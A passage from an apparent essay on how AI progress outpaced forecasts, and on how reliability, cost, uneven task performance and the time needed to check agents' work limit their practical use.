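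In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

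This is fairly strong evidence that experts' forecasts have been too cautious about mathematics, programming and benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, where *AI 2027* was much too optimistic about the length of tasks that models could complete. The 2025 essay on reasoning failures predicted that models would keep improving at mathematics and programming but would produce few new results and fail to generalize to other fields. The new proofs of 2026 contradict the prediction about results. The prediction about other fields has held up better so far, since METR found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

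### Limits that matter even if they are temporary

A limit that lasts two years can still determine what people can safely use AI for in that time. Reliability is the clearest example. An agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks is useful to a researcher who can discard its failures, but not to a hospital that has to act on every answer.

Cost also restricts who can use these systems. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, and one in ten spent $23,000 or more. METR has valued an expert's time at about $144 an hour, so the median researcher's agents cost about as much per day as two more experts. That can be worth paying for a company competing to build the next model, but few employers could afford it for all their staff.

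Performance is also uneven within a single workplace. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. An overall success rate is therefore a poor guide for an employer with an unusual mix of tasks, and it is even less reliable in settings where nobody has tested the agents.

Checking may matter most, because it determines how much the other limits cost. Suppose a task would take a person *t* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the person has to do the task herself whenever the agent fails, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours of her time. It therefore saves time only if

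*c* < *p* × *t*

If an AI system has a 46% success rate on a three-hour task, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than about 83 minutes. A programmer with good tests can check the work in seconds, but judging whether a research plan is sensible may take as long as writing one.

Automatic checks also let an agent find and correct its own mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that once an agent can do this well enough, the length of a task hardly matters, and each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. If so, horizons on easily checked software work could grow faster than the trend while poor judgement holds agents back elsewhere. In physics, chemistry and biology, checking often means running an experiment, which a faster model doesn't shorten.
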